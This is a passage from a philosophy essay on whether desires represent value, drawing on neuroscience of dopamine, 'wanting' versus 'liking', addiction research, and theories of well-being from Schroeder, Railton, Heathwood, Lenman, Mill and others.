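In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desires drive this learning. On his view, Nora wants tea if her brain treats tea as a reward, so that getting it or missing it changes her later behaviour. Making tea and enjoying it are common effects of the desire, but not part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view has a surprising consequence. A creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in this way.

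On this theory, desires can hardly be inaccurate. Nora can expect too much from the café's tea, but her desire itself can't be mistaken, because it is what makes tea a reward for her.

Timothy Schroeder also uses neuroscience to argue against what he calls cognitivism, the view that a single kind of state moves us to act, and that this state is a belief, a judgement, a perception or something similar. His main target is Scanlon's view that judgements about reasons move us, but he also counts Stampe and Oddie as cognitivists. He starts from an account of how the brain produces movement:

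1. What a person sees and thinks prepares many possible movements at once. The sight of a friend may prepare both a hug and a handshake.
2. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold all these movements back by default.
3. The basal ganglia release a movement in response to perceptions and thoughts combined with dopamine from the reward system.
4. So action normally depends on a reward signal as well as on perception and thought, and cognitivists have to say what that signal is.

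A cognitivist could say that the reward signal isn't needed to release a movement. Timothy Schroeder replies that movements that occur without the normal release are like the tics of Tourette syndrome. Perceptions and thoughts can also release a movement with little help from the current reward signal, but only out of habit, and habits depend on earlier dopamine signals. He cites an experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether arbitrary pictures predicted rain or shine. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy people, though they couldn't remember the training. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine cells, remembered the training but kept guessing almost at random.

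Two observations count against the idea that the reward signal is itself a judgement about reasons. People with severe Parkinson's disease have great difficulty starting to move, yet they don't change what they say they have reason to do. Activity in the reward system also normally causes pleasure, whereas judging that one has a reason to do something normally doesn't. A cognitivist might reply that the signal is only one part of such a judgement. Timothy Schroeder answers that the mere taste of a mango can activate the reward system and move someone to take another slice. If only judgements about reasons can produce actions, taking the slice isn't an action.

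These arguments do less damage to the perceptual view than to Scanlon's. The mango example fits the view that desires are appearances, since on that view a mango can appear good to someone who makes no judgement about it. Timothy Schroeder would say that the brain represents only the taste, and that the connection to the reward system adds motivation but no evaluation. A map of the brain can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same connections and differ over whether treating a taste as a reward amounts to representing it as good.

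### Pleasure without dopamine

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson give dopamine a different role. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward?* (1998), they used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. They then watched the rats' faces to find out whether the animals still enjoyed tastes, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine. The rats that had lost dopamine reacted normally to both.

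Berridge and Robinson think dopamine produces incentive salience, which makes a thing, or a cue for it, attractive enough to pursue. They concluded that it doesn't produce pleasure or learning about rewards. They call incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, and the pleasure reaction "liking". In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge treat "liking", "wanting" and learning as three separable parts of reward. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson write that large and robust brain systems generate "wanting", while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need dopamine.

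If they are right, the philosopher Carolyn Morillo was mistaken to identify pleasure with the release of dopamine. Their conclusion is also awkward for Timothy Schroeder, whose theory says the reward system's essential job is learning. He can point to the people with Parkinson's disease who couldn't learn to predict the weather, and he already holds that dopamine both releases movements immediately and shapes habits slowly. But then he needs to explain why desire is the slow effect rather than the immediate one.

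Rolls (2025) questions how separate wanting and liking are. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that whatever makes something a goal for an animal explains both why the animal works for it and how the animal feels on getting it. This would be simpler, since evolution would need to specify each goal only once. Rolls describes incentive salience as a conditioned tendency to approach rewards, which is narrower than what most people mean by wanting.

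### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether cravings come only from remembered pleasures. They repeatedly showed rats a metal lever and then gave them a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

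The simple rule for updating expectations can't explain why the rats wanted the lever before they had tasted the salt again. Suppose their experience had given the lever a value of −4, and salt was now worth +4 to them. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value would still be −4 when it reappeared, and would rise to 0 only after they tasted the salt.

The rats' wanting conflicted with their memories of the salt, but not with how much they would now enjoy it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that a lack of sodium greatly increases both "wanting" and "liking" for salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes this as part of a general pattern, in which food is more pleasant to the hungry and warmth to the cold. So the rats suddenly wanted something that they needed and would have enjoyed, but would have passed up if they had relied on past experience.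 This is some of the best evidence that wanting can respond to what is good for an animal.

The response to need isn't exact. Peter Railton, another contributor to Lauria and Deonna's collection, mentions dogs that remained eager to eat when a feeding tube kept their stomachs full. Dopamine's role is also less clear-cut than the theory suggests. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports no effect on animals' appetite for salt when dopamine receptors were blocked in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation. Inactivating the whole region did reduce their motivation to get salt. But *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (Loh, Hurh and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine activity changes when an animal learns to dislike a taste. This suggests that the system responds to what a taste has come to mean for the animal, as well as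 to the taste itself.

### Rats drawn to a painful rod

Wanting can also go badly wrong. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made cells in rats' amygdalas sensitive to light so that they could activate them with a laser. The amygdala is a brain region that helps to give things emotional significance. They put the rats in a chamber with an electrified rod and switched on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

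Six control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, and most tried to bury it. The 16 rats with light-sensitive cells kept going back. They averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and many chewed the rod. They flinched at each shock just as the control rats did, so the laser had apparently not made the shocks painless.

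The experimenters then put a barrier between the rod and some of the rats. All five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each in a 15-minute session, while the five control rats crossed once at most. In another test, stimulated rats repeatedly poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. This behaviour is difficult to dismiss as a twitch or a reflex, because the rats overcame a new obstacle and worked for a mere reminder of the rod.

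The stimulated rats took no special interest in a wooden block or in a similar rod with no current, so the laser didn't make everything attractive. When the experimenters left the laser off, seven of eight rats cut their contact with the electrified rod by more than half, and the rats began trying to bury it.

Warlow and colleagues show that an animal can be strongly attracted to something that causes it pain and has no apparent benefit. They don't show how often this happens without laser stimulation, and rare errors don't discredit wanting any more than they discredit sight. To know whether wanting is unreliable in ordinary life, we need cases in which it goes wrong without an experimenter intervening.

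### Addiction in people

Addiction is the best-known case. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of research on impulses, reports that people's "wanting" should generally rise and fall with their "liking", but that people with addictions can want a drug intensely long after it stops giving them pleasure. Berridge and Robinson explain this by proposing that drugs make the brain's "wanting" system excessively sensitive to the drug and its cues, without a matching increase in "liking". *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies the same distinction to gamblers, linking "wanting" to the anticipation of a reward and "liking" to the outcome. A gambler might therefore feel increasingly drawn to betting without enjoying wins any more than before.

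The evidence is less direct for people than for rats. Researchers cannot ethically remove a person's dopamine to see what he still enjoys, and someone craving a drug may misjudge how much pleasure it gives him. Some people also take a drug to relieve withdrawal, so they want something that will make them feel better, at least briefly. Still, many people with addictions know that the drug harms them and say that they no longer enjoy it, and it would be odd to assume that they are all mistaken.

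### Can desires learn?

Railton thinks that desires are built to become more accurate with experience. In his chapter, he describes a desire as a compound of feeling and motivation that works like this:

1. A person feels drawn to some possibility, for example having a certain career.
2. This feeling leads her to expect that it will be satisfying or beneficial, and moves her to pursue it.
3. If it turns out better or worse than she expected, the feeling becomes stronger or weaker.

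Railton's example is a law graduate who dreams of working for a leading New York firm. She becomes a partner ahead of schedule and finds that this isn't the life she wants after all. A follower of Hume could say that she has corrected only a belief, since she always wanted a satisfying life and has discovered that a partnership doesn't provide one. Railton replies, using Hume's remarks, that people can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a near one and still want the near one more. Because correcting a belief may leave a desire unchanged, desires need their own way of learning.

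Like Gregory, Railton thinks a desire can have both directions of fit, but he assigns them to its two parts. The lawyer's feeling of attraction should match how good a partnership would be, while her motivation is directed at making the world match her goal. He argues that experience can make attraction more accurate, just as it can make a degree of confidence more accurate, even though neither is true or false.

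The account fits Nora's experience with the café, and it explains why people's tastes in everyday things are often a good guide to what they will enjoy. It gives less reason to trust desires about careers, marriages and children. The lawyer needed years to discover her mistake, and few people can try several careers long enough to compare them. Someone who wants flowers on her grave will never get any feedback. Railton acknowledges that his argument covers only core cases of desire. He also notes that experience may be unrepresentative, and that people can learn only about features they can recognise. If the café's tea gives Nora headaches a day later and she blames the weather, her desire for tea won't change.

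Salt-deprived rats do better than Railton's model in one respect, because their wants changed before they had any pleasing or disappointing outcome to learn from. In addiction, the learning that the model describes fails. In Railton's terms, the addict's motivation is no longer regulated by the feeling that should regulate it, so disappointment doesn't weaken it. A misleading advertisement makes a product look better than it is but leaves the learning intact, so someone who buys an advertised watch and finds that it doesn't make him more confident may want the next one less.

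### Are cravings desires?

Separating "wanting" from "liking" doesn't by itself show that wanting is a poor guide to value, because enjoyment isn't the only thing worth having. Someone may want to finish a difficult proof or sit with a dying friend without expecting to enjoy it, and be right to want it. But this doesn't justify wanting the electrified rod, or a drug that brings neither pleasure nor anything else the addict cares about.

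A defender of the perceptual view could say that these cravings aren't desires. Gregory, who holds the belief view, similarly suggests in a note to his chapter that a kleptomaniac doesn't act on his desires at all. Berridge and Robinson's terminology gives the defender some support. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because the state they describe differs from wanting in the ordinary sense and need not involve a conscious goal.

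But it is hard to maintain that cravings aren't desires. A man with an addiction may save money, lie to his family and arrange his whole week around buying a drug, so his craving passes Döring and Eker's planning test for a desire. On Berridge and Robinson's account, the brain systems behind his craving also generate "wanting" for ordinary rewards such as food, so the defender can't dismiss it as an intrusion like a tic. She would need an independent reason to exclude it. And an observer who hopes to learn what is good from what people want would first have to find out which of their wants are really desires, when cravings and desires can lead to the same behaviour and feel much the same.

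The defender might do better to accept that cravings are desires and treat them as illusions. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes incentive salience as a quality that turns something merely perceived into something attractive and hard to ignore. The drug may therefore look good to someone who knows it will do nothing for him, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. This reply preserves the perceptual view, though we can't confirm that the rod looks good to a rat. On this account, however, an appearance of value can grow stronger while the enjoyment and the benefit both shrink, so the strength of an addict's craving doesn't show how good the drug would be for him.

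## If people want different things, can value be independent of desire?

If desires can be mistaken, an addict who craves a drug that does nothing for him is mistaken. When two people want different things, it is harder to say who, if anyone, is mistaken. Suppose two mothers each want their own daughter to win the same scholarship. Either girl's winning would be good, so both desires may be correct, like those of de Sousa's diner, who wants shrimp and also wants custard. But each mother also prefers that her own daughter win. On the perceptual view, a preference is an appearance that one thing is better than another. If value doesn't depend on who perceives it, the two outcomes can't each be better than the other, so at least one mother must be wrong, though neither seems to be.

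*Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness*, an article on the value of nature, describes a case in which finding fault would be even stranger. Erin grew up beside some wetlands and loves the egrets there. When the hedge fund she works for backs a development that would destroy the wetlands, she resigns and starts a campaign to save them. Tammy, ten thousand miles away, loves the takahe, a New Zealand bird with only about two hundred left. She isn't suited to fieldwork, so she keeps her well-paid job in property and gives her spare money to a fund for the bird. Egrets are not endangered worldwide, so saving the takahe would plausibly do more good than saving the wetlands. If everyone ought to prefer the better outcome, Erin should apparently go back to the hedge fund and donate her earnings to save the takahe, which is hard to believe.

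A realist could accept that such preferences are mistaken. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, proposes that our special concern for ourselves and similar partial attitudes are a kind of illusion. Her own daughter's winning would then look better to each mother without being better, just as one of the Müller-Lyer lines looks longer although they are the same length.

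If desires represent what is good from no particular point of view, illusions will be extremely common. Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, argue that illusions depend on a background of accurate perceptions. On the usual explanation, one of the Müller-Lyer lines looks longer because, in an environment full of buildings, lines that look longer in that way usually are longer. Milona and Schroeder describe Larry, who wants to help the homeless in his neighbourhood, but also wants to impress his peers and wants his own child to win a prestigious fellowship. Nothing is wrong with Larry, and most people are like him. If desires did represent value this way, a large share of normal desires would be inaccurate, with no background of accurate ones to explain the errors.

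It doesn't help to suppose that desires represent what is good for the person who has them, because people also want things that don't benefit them. Kunal hopes that a friend of a friend will get a promotion, which will normally do nothing for Kunal. Because of such cases, Milona and Schroeder prefer to say that desires present reasons. A realist who says that desires present goodness must explain how preferences that favor particular people can be accurate.

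One explanation is that it is sometimes permissible to prefer either of two things. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Suppose Erin's wetlands and a grassland in Colorado are valuable in such different ways that neither is better. They don't seem exactly equal either, because a slight improvement to the wetlands wouldn't clearly make them better than the grassland. On Rabinowicz's account, people may then prefer either. But if saving the takahe is better than saving the wetlands, everyone, including Erin, ought to prefer saving the takahe. And if the grassland and the wetlands were exactly equal in value, she ought to be indifferent between them.

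### Value seen from a position

Oddie argues that desires show value from a particular position, as sight shows size from a particular distance. If two towers are equally tall, the nearer one takes up more of your view, while the other takes up more of the view of someone at the opposite end of the street. Neither of you misperceives them. According to a passage Chappell quotes, experiences of value "not only can but should be perspectival", so a realist need not condemn people for wanting different things.

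*Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness* applies this idea to a painful choice. Your daughter and a stranger are in equally terrible pain, and there is only one dose of morphine. You want your daughter to have it because her pain is closer to you and so looms larger. You can want this even if you don't believe her pain is worse and you care about the stranger's too.

A simple illustration, with invented numbers and an invented formula, shows how this could work. Suppose that the good of each of two children is worth 10. A parent stands at distance 1 from one child and at distance 5 from the other, and the pull that the parent feels is the value divided by the distance:

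- Nearer child: 10 ÷ 1 = 10
- Farther child: 10 ÷ 5 = 2

The farther child's own parent feels the same pulls in reverse, so the two parents have opposite preferences. But if each parent multiplies each pull by that child's distance, both get 10 for each child. Their preferences are therefore consistent with a single set of facts about value.

The formula still leaves room for mistakes. A parent who felt no pull towards the farther child's good would be mistaken, since a value of 10 should exert some pull from any distance. Partiality also has a limit. The farther child's good should pull harder than the nearer child's once it is worth more than 50, for instance if the farther child needs an operation and the nearer child wants a bicycle.

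The formula also lets distance matter when the values are unequal. If the farther child's good were worth 11, its pull would be only 2.2, and the parent would still prefer the nearer child's good. *Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness* defends this result by arguing that distance can hardly decide between two exactly equal goods and then stop mattering once one of them is slightly better. So Erin may be able to prefer saving her wetlands even if saving the takahe is better.

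### What fixes the distance?

The article concedes that the idea of distance from a value is "somewhat metaphorical". This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer values from desires. We can measure how far away a tower is without knowing how tall it is. But if our only sign that a child is far from someone is that she cares little about him, we can't correct for distance. A pull of 2 could come from a value of 10 at distance 5, a value of 2 at distance 1 or a value of 40 at distance 20.

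Comparing people can sometimes let us correct for distance without already knowing the values. Suppose two women are equally devoted mothers and neither has met the other's child. We may then assume that each stands at the same distance, *a*, from her own child. If each feels a pull of 10 towards her own child's good, each child's good is worth 10*a*. We don't know *a*, but the two goods must be equal in value.

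However, we have to know which facts count as distance. A racist feels little concern for people of another race. If a difference in race counts as distance, his preferences are as accurate as the mothers'. Most of us would say that it doesn't, and that he is wrong about how much other people's suffering matters. But it is hard to see how we could know this without already knowing that parenthood can justify special concern and that race can't. Correcting for distance therefore requires some knowledge of ethics, even if it doesn't require knowing how good each outcome is.

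Sight sometimes depends on prior knowledge too, since we judge how far away a car is partly by knowing how big cars are. But we can also check the distance by walking over to the car. The closest we can come to that with a stranger is getting to know him. We may well care more about him afterwards, but perhaps only because we have become fond of him, not because we see his good more clearly.

The comparison with sight is also less helpful when people have to act. Someone choosing between two equal fields doesn't offer more for the nearer one because it looks bigger. If a mother prefers her own daughter only because her daughter is closer, perhaps she should correct for that before deciding who gets the morphine. *Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness* holds that if Erin's preference is fitting, it is also fitting for her to be more motivated to save the wetlands, and that we then can't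 fittingly criticise her for doing so. The comparison with sight shows how her preference could be free of error, but it doesn't show why she should act on the uncorrected appearance.

The article also offers a solution that doesn't rely on distance. Oliver and Orlando are competing for Olympic gold in a ski race. If people want states of the world, Oliver wants a world in which Oliver wins, and Orlando wants a world in which Orlando wins. But in a sense they want the same thing, to win gold. The article suggests that people want to have properties, such as winning gold, and that these properties are also what is good or bad. Both skiers can then be right that winning gold is good, even though only one of them can win it.

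Erin wants to save a place she has known and loved since childhood, and on this account that may be better than giving money to save a species she has never seen. Tammy is not disagreeing with her, because Tammy has no such history with the wetlands and so can't do what Erin is doing.

But one person's accurate preferences can now conflict. The article imagines an asteroid that will destroy either your planet or a slightly more valuable twin planet. It is better to survive with your family than to be destroyed, and it is also slightly better that the more valuable planet survives. You could correctly prefer both outcomes, though only one is possible. It also becomes harder to learn from desires how the world should be. We might learn from Oliver's desire that winning gold is worth doing, but not that Oliver should win.

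### Value that comes from desire

A quicker way to explain why neither skier is mistaken is to say that winning would be good for each of them because he wants to win. The desire-fulfilment theory of well-being implies this. In its simplest form, the theory is that what is good in itself for us is getting what we want (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Most supporters add that the more strongly we want something, the more we benefit from getting it.

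This is a theory of what is good for a person. Thomas Hobbes went further and wrote that there is "nothing simply or absolutely" good or evil, but someone can accept the theory of well-being without agreeing with him. A committee choosing between the two daughters may learn from the theory how much each girl would benefit from the scholarship, but it would need another principle to decide who should win.

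The best argument for the theory is that it seems impossible to benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. Friendship and knowledge may seem good for everyone whatever they want, but nearly everyone wants them. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they would not benefit a strange person who truly had no interest in them. Realists can answer that friendship may still be good for people who lose interest in nearly everything when they are depressed. A supporter of the theory would have to say that it is good for them only because of other desires they have or will have, such as the desire to feel less miserable.

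In its simplest form, the theory makes it very hard for desires to be mistaken. People can be wrong about means, as when someone wants snow in the mountains for a skiing trip that she later has to cancel. But if she has a basic desire for something, meaning she wants it for its own sake, then getting it is good in itself for her because she wants it.

Heathwood defends this even in a case where the desire looks obviously mistaken. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe cherry allergy. Eating the pie would be bad for him on the whole, because it would frustrate many of his other desires, such as not to feel sick and to go for a hike. But Heathwood thinks eating it would still be good in itself for him, because he wants it so much. So his desire would be inaccurate only if it presented the pie as good on the whole.

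However, the theory leads to contradiction for certain desires. Suppose a man loathes himself and his only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has everything he wants, so the theory implies that he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is.

Other cases have led philosophers to add conditions to the theory. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. Parfit strongly wants him to recover, and he does, but Parfit never hears about it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Heathwood considers the condition that people benefit from getting what they want only if they are aware of getting it. But this condition seems to imply that a wife's secret affair doesn't harm her husband if he never finds out and it affects nothing else he cares about.

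Parfit also imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he would give you all the doses you need. If your life goes better the more strong desires you fulfil, you should accept, but few people would. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects truly appeal to the person, which would exclude Berridge's "wanting" without "liking". This restriction brings the desire theory close to Johnston's view of which desires reveal value. It also allows basic desires to be mistaken, because the addict may want the drug for its own sake and gain nothing by getting it.

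### Chocolate and vanilla

The case for desire-dependent value is strongest in matters of taste. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, considers a man who orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. If asked to justify his choice, he can simply say he wanted chocolate. Hardly anyone thinks that chocolate is objectively the better flavour and that people who order vanilla have failed to notice this. Appealing to distance doesn't help either, because someone who prefers vanilla may have eaten chocolate every day for years.

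Lenman (2018) gives a similar example in *The Primacy of the Passions*. Warthogs no doubt look alluring to other warthogs. We differ from them in what we like, and we have no reason to think they can see something in each other that we can't.

A realist can reply that enjoyment is what is good, and that different people enjoy different things. The man has a reason to choose chocolate because he will enjoy it more, and his desire is a sign of this because people usually learn what they enjoy. But his desire could be a false sign. Lenman imagines watching a programme about skiing, thinking it looks fun, booking a holiday and then hating it.

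Heathwood accepts this reply but asks what enjoyment is, and concludes that to enjoy an experience is to want to be having it while one is having it. Enjoyment doesn't seem to be one particular feeling, since sunbathing and solving a Sudoku have no obvious sensation in common. It doesn't seem to be a quality of the experience itself either. Some people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, and others don't mind it. If the unpleasantness were in the sound, one group would have to be wrong about whether it is unpleasant. A perfume can also become sickening after an hour even if it smells the same.

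If he is right, the realist's explanation of the man's choice contains a desire after all. But the man will have this desire while he eats the ice cream, and it is only one part of his enjoyment, so it doesn't follow that wanting chocolate in the shop makes chocolate good for him. A realist can say that it is good for people to have experiences they want while having them, even if nobody had thought of wanting this. On her account, the man's desire in the shop is a prediction about a later desire, and it may be a poor one. Matters of taste therefore show that some of what is good for us depends on our desires, but not that all value does.

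### What we would want if we knew more

Many people who think value depends on desire want to say that the man with the allergy is making a mistake when he wants the pie. They can say this if they accept the informed-desire theory, according to which what is good for him is what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts except those about what is good. The theory must exclude those facts because it would otherwise use facts about value to explain what value is.

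In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis applied a similar idea to value in general. He held that something is good if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving doesn't value his drug. The ideal conditions include imagining the thing as fully as possible. If Erin and Tammy would come to value the same things after imagining everything fully, there is a single answer to what is good, and either of them may now be wrong about it. If they would still differ, what is good depends on who "we" refers to. Lewis didn't claim to know that everyone would agree.

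James Griffin raised a difficulty for the theory that what is good for people is what their better-informed selves would want. If he fully appreciated caviar, he might want some, but he actually has no taste for it, so serving it to him would not benefit him. The usual solution is to ask what his informed self would want his actual self to have. Heathwood points out that the informed self might find the actual Griffin's ignorance pathetic and wish him ill. If we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for Griffin, the theory becomes circular, because it explains what is good for him in terms of someone who wants what is good for him.

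Information may also leave strange desires unchanged. John Rawls imagined a highly intelligent man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in city squares and well-trimmed lawns. He may know everything about grass and his other options and still want to count it. If a supporter of the theory insists that nobody who fully understood his options would live like this, but believes so only because the life seems worthless, she is treating its value as independent of desire. To be consistent, she should accept that counting grass is good for him, though she might add that people can criticise his life in other ways.

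David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that anyone could be as fully informed as such theories require. To compare two lives, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives can only be experienced by someone who doesn't know about others. Someone who remembers living in several large cities can't find out what life in a secluded religious community is like for a member who has never considered leaving. If she forgets each life before trying the next, she must later recover all her memories at once to compare them, and it is unclear why we should trust what she wants after that.

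Connie Rosati raises a related worry in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). What a life is like depends partly on the personality of whoever lives it, so perhaps no single personality can appreciate every life. And if a woman had to become a very different person to take in all the information, she might ask why that person's desires should determine what is good for her.

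A defender can reply that Nora doesn't need to know what every possible life is like to decide whether to drink tea, only how tea would affect her. This makes the theory more realistic, but the defender must now explain which facts are relevant. They can't be all the facts that would change Nora's mind, because a vivid film of what goes on in her stomach might put her off lunch, even though lunch would do her good. And if they are the facts that bear on whether lunch is good for her, the theory is circular again. Heathwood's simplest version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what people would want if they were different. But on that version, the man's desire for the pie is no longer a mistake.

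### Wanting things for reasons

A different objection applies to every theory on which value comes from desire. People seem to want things because they are good, not the other way round. If someone asks why you want peace, you will mention the deaths and suffering it would prevent. Heathwood sets out a stronger form of the objection, which Parfit puts by saying that theories that base our reasons on desires "are built on sand". On this version, a desire we have no reason for is arbitrary, and so can't give us a reason to do anything.

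Lenman accepts that people want peace because it is valuable, but he thinks that its value still depends on desire. A peace treaty is good because it ends a war, and war is bad because it costs lives and settles conflicts in favour of the powerful, whether or not they are in the right. People who reason like this justify each value by appealing to others, and hardly mention their own desires. But if someone asks what justifies the whole network of values, Lenman thinks the only answer is that it is what we wholeheartedly care about. So he holds that we want things because they are valuable when we consider them one at a time ("locally"), but that things are valuable because we, at our best, desire them when we consider all our values together ("globally").

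By "at our best", Lenman means after reflection, because our desires otherwise conflict badly. He tests which of his own desires he endorses by imagining a pill that would cure his short-sightedness. He would take it if it also removed his weakness for lemonade, but not if it removed his love of Benjamin Britten's operas. He doesn't think this kind of reflection detects value. In his view, our senses are normally reliable, whereas our desires constantly go wrong and need policing.

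Lenman doesn't think people are automatically right about what is good for them. If a man is indifferent to agony that he will suffer next year, he has a reason to avoid it anyway. Lenman can say this without contradicting himself, but he says it from within his own network of values. Suppose a community had thought carefully about its values and wholeheartedly endorsed cruelty. Lenman could call it wrong, but he accepts that there is no standpoint outside all such networks from which to show that it is wrong. This will dissatisfy most realists. However, when Oddie's realist corrects for distance, she too must rely on what she already thinks about parenthood and race. She believes there is a fact for her to be right or wrong about, but she can't check whether she is right without using other judgements about value.

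### How the theories compare

If value is independent of desire, two people's opposite desires can be evidence about the same facts, as long as we allow for each person's perspective. If what is good for people is getting what they want, each desire bears only on what is good for the person who has it, and there is no disagreement to resolve. If what is good is what people would want on reflection, an actual desire is evidence of what is good only to the extent that it would survive reflection.

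Of the theories in the table, only the simple desire-fulfilment theory implies that a basic desire can't be mistaken about whether its object is good in itself for the person, setting aside paradoxes like the self-loathing man's. If its supporters add a requirement of awareness, appeal or better information, someone can want a thing for its own sake and gain nothing by getting it.

| Theory | What an actual desire is evidence of | Can a basic desire be mistaken? |
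|---|---|---|
| Value realism, with desires showing value from a position | Independent value, after correcting for distance | Yes, if the thing isn't good |
| Simple desire-fulfilment theory | The desirer's own good | No |
| Desire-fulfilment theory that requires awareness or appeal | The desirer's own good, if the desire meets the condition | Yes, if it doesn't meet the condition |
| Informed-desire theory | What the person would want on reflection, and so her own good | Yes, if she wouldn't want it once informed |
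| Lewis's dispositional theory | What we would value on reflection | Yes, if we wouldn't value it under ideal conditions |
| Lenman's view | What we would endorse at our best | Yes, if we wouldn't endorse it on reflection |

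## Is wanting something evidence that it is good?

Desire may be evidence of value even though someone can want a thing for its own sake and be mistaken about it. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the one thing worth having as an end, but he admitted that nobody can prove such a claim in the ordinary way. He thought we could appeal to desire on the question of what to aim for, as we appeal to our senses on basic questions of fact. Just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, he wrote, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce that anything is desirable" is that people desire it.

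G. E. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, replies that "desirable" doesn't work like "visible". "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what we ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what we ought to detest. So although people can see whatever they do see, it doesn't follow that they ought to want whatever they do want. "Are not bad desires also possible?", Moore asks. He also points out that Mill himself writes of better and nobler objects of desire, which would make little sense if things were good in proportion to how much people wanted them.

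Moore's objection is decisive if Mill was defining "good" as "desired", or trying to deduce one from the other. But Mill wrote "evidence", and he had already said that ordinary proof was unavailable. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defends a reading on which desires support judgements of value roughly as sense experience supports judgements about the world. "It looks red" doesn't mean "it is red", and a thing can look red without being red, but we would know little about colours if we ignored how things look. On this reading, the bad desires Moore cites are misleading evidence, like optical illusions.

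What Mill says about habit later in the chapter supports this reading. We sometimes want a thing only because we are in the habit of pursuing it, and Mill says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". The origin of a desire matters if desires are evidence of what is good, but it wouldn't matter if "good" just meant "desired".

Tim Mawson distinguishes two ways to understand Mill's confidence in what people want as an end. Mill may have been a realist who was optimistic that people are good at recognising what is worth wanting. Or he may have thought that people's attitudes determine what is worth wanting, the reading Mawson chooses. Desires are evidence of something beyond themselves only on the first reading.

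On either reading, "sole" is hard to defend, because we also learn what is good from how things turn out and from other people's advice. Mill would have seen less need for these sources, since he thought that wanting a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same psychological fact. Berridge and Robinson's work on "wanting" without "liking" makes that doubtful. Mill also needs another step to get from each person's desire for her own happiness to the conclusion that the general happiness is good. Nora's desire to be happy is at most evidence that her happiness is good, and it doesn't show how good her happiness is compared with anyone else's.

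### From appearance to belief

Defenders of the perceptual view can give Mill's idea a more careful form, using a principle that Michael Huemer calls phenomenal conservatism:

1. If something seems to be so to a person, she has some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater.
2. If a person wants something, it seems good to her.
3. So if a person wants something, she has some justification for believing that it is good, unless she has a defeater.

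Suppose Nora walks past a pottery studio and finds that she wants to learn to make pots. She knows nothing for or against it. According to the argument, her desire gives her some reason, though perhaps not much, to believe that learning would be good.

The second premise is the perceptual view itself. The first premise is attractive mainly because it avoids scepticism. If we had to show that our eyes were reliable before we could trust them, we could never start, because every test of eyesight relies on the senses. But some philosophers think the first premise is too generous, and would add that an appearance justifies a belief only if it comes from a reliable process. The argument would then work only if desires have some tendency to track what is good.

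Susanna Siegel's work on perception suggests another problem with the first premise. Suppose Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. It would be odd if she could then cite how his face looks as support for her belief. The same can happen with desires. If Nora has talked herself into believing that potters are serene, and the studio attracts her only for that reason, the attraction gives her no further evidence that pottery would do her good. Defenders of the premise can say that she has a defeater once she notices where the attraction came from, but they have more trouble with the case in which she never notices.

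### Reasons by default

Uriah Kriegel's *Justifying Desires* (2013) defends a similar principle without relying on appearances. Kriegel starts from Gilbert Harman's view that people are entitled to keep any belief unless they have a special reason to give it up. Philosophers have usually required beliefs to pass a test first, such as resting on secure foundations or fitting well with the person's other beliefs. Harman thinks these tests lead to scepticism, since nobody has shown that our belief in an external world passes them. On his view, we can justify that belief just by observing that we have no special reason to give it up.

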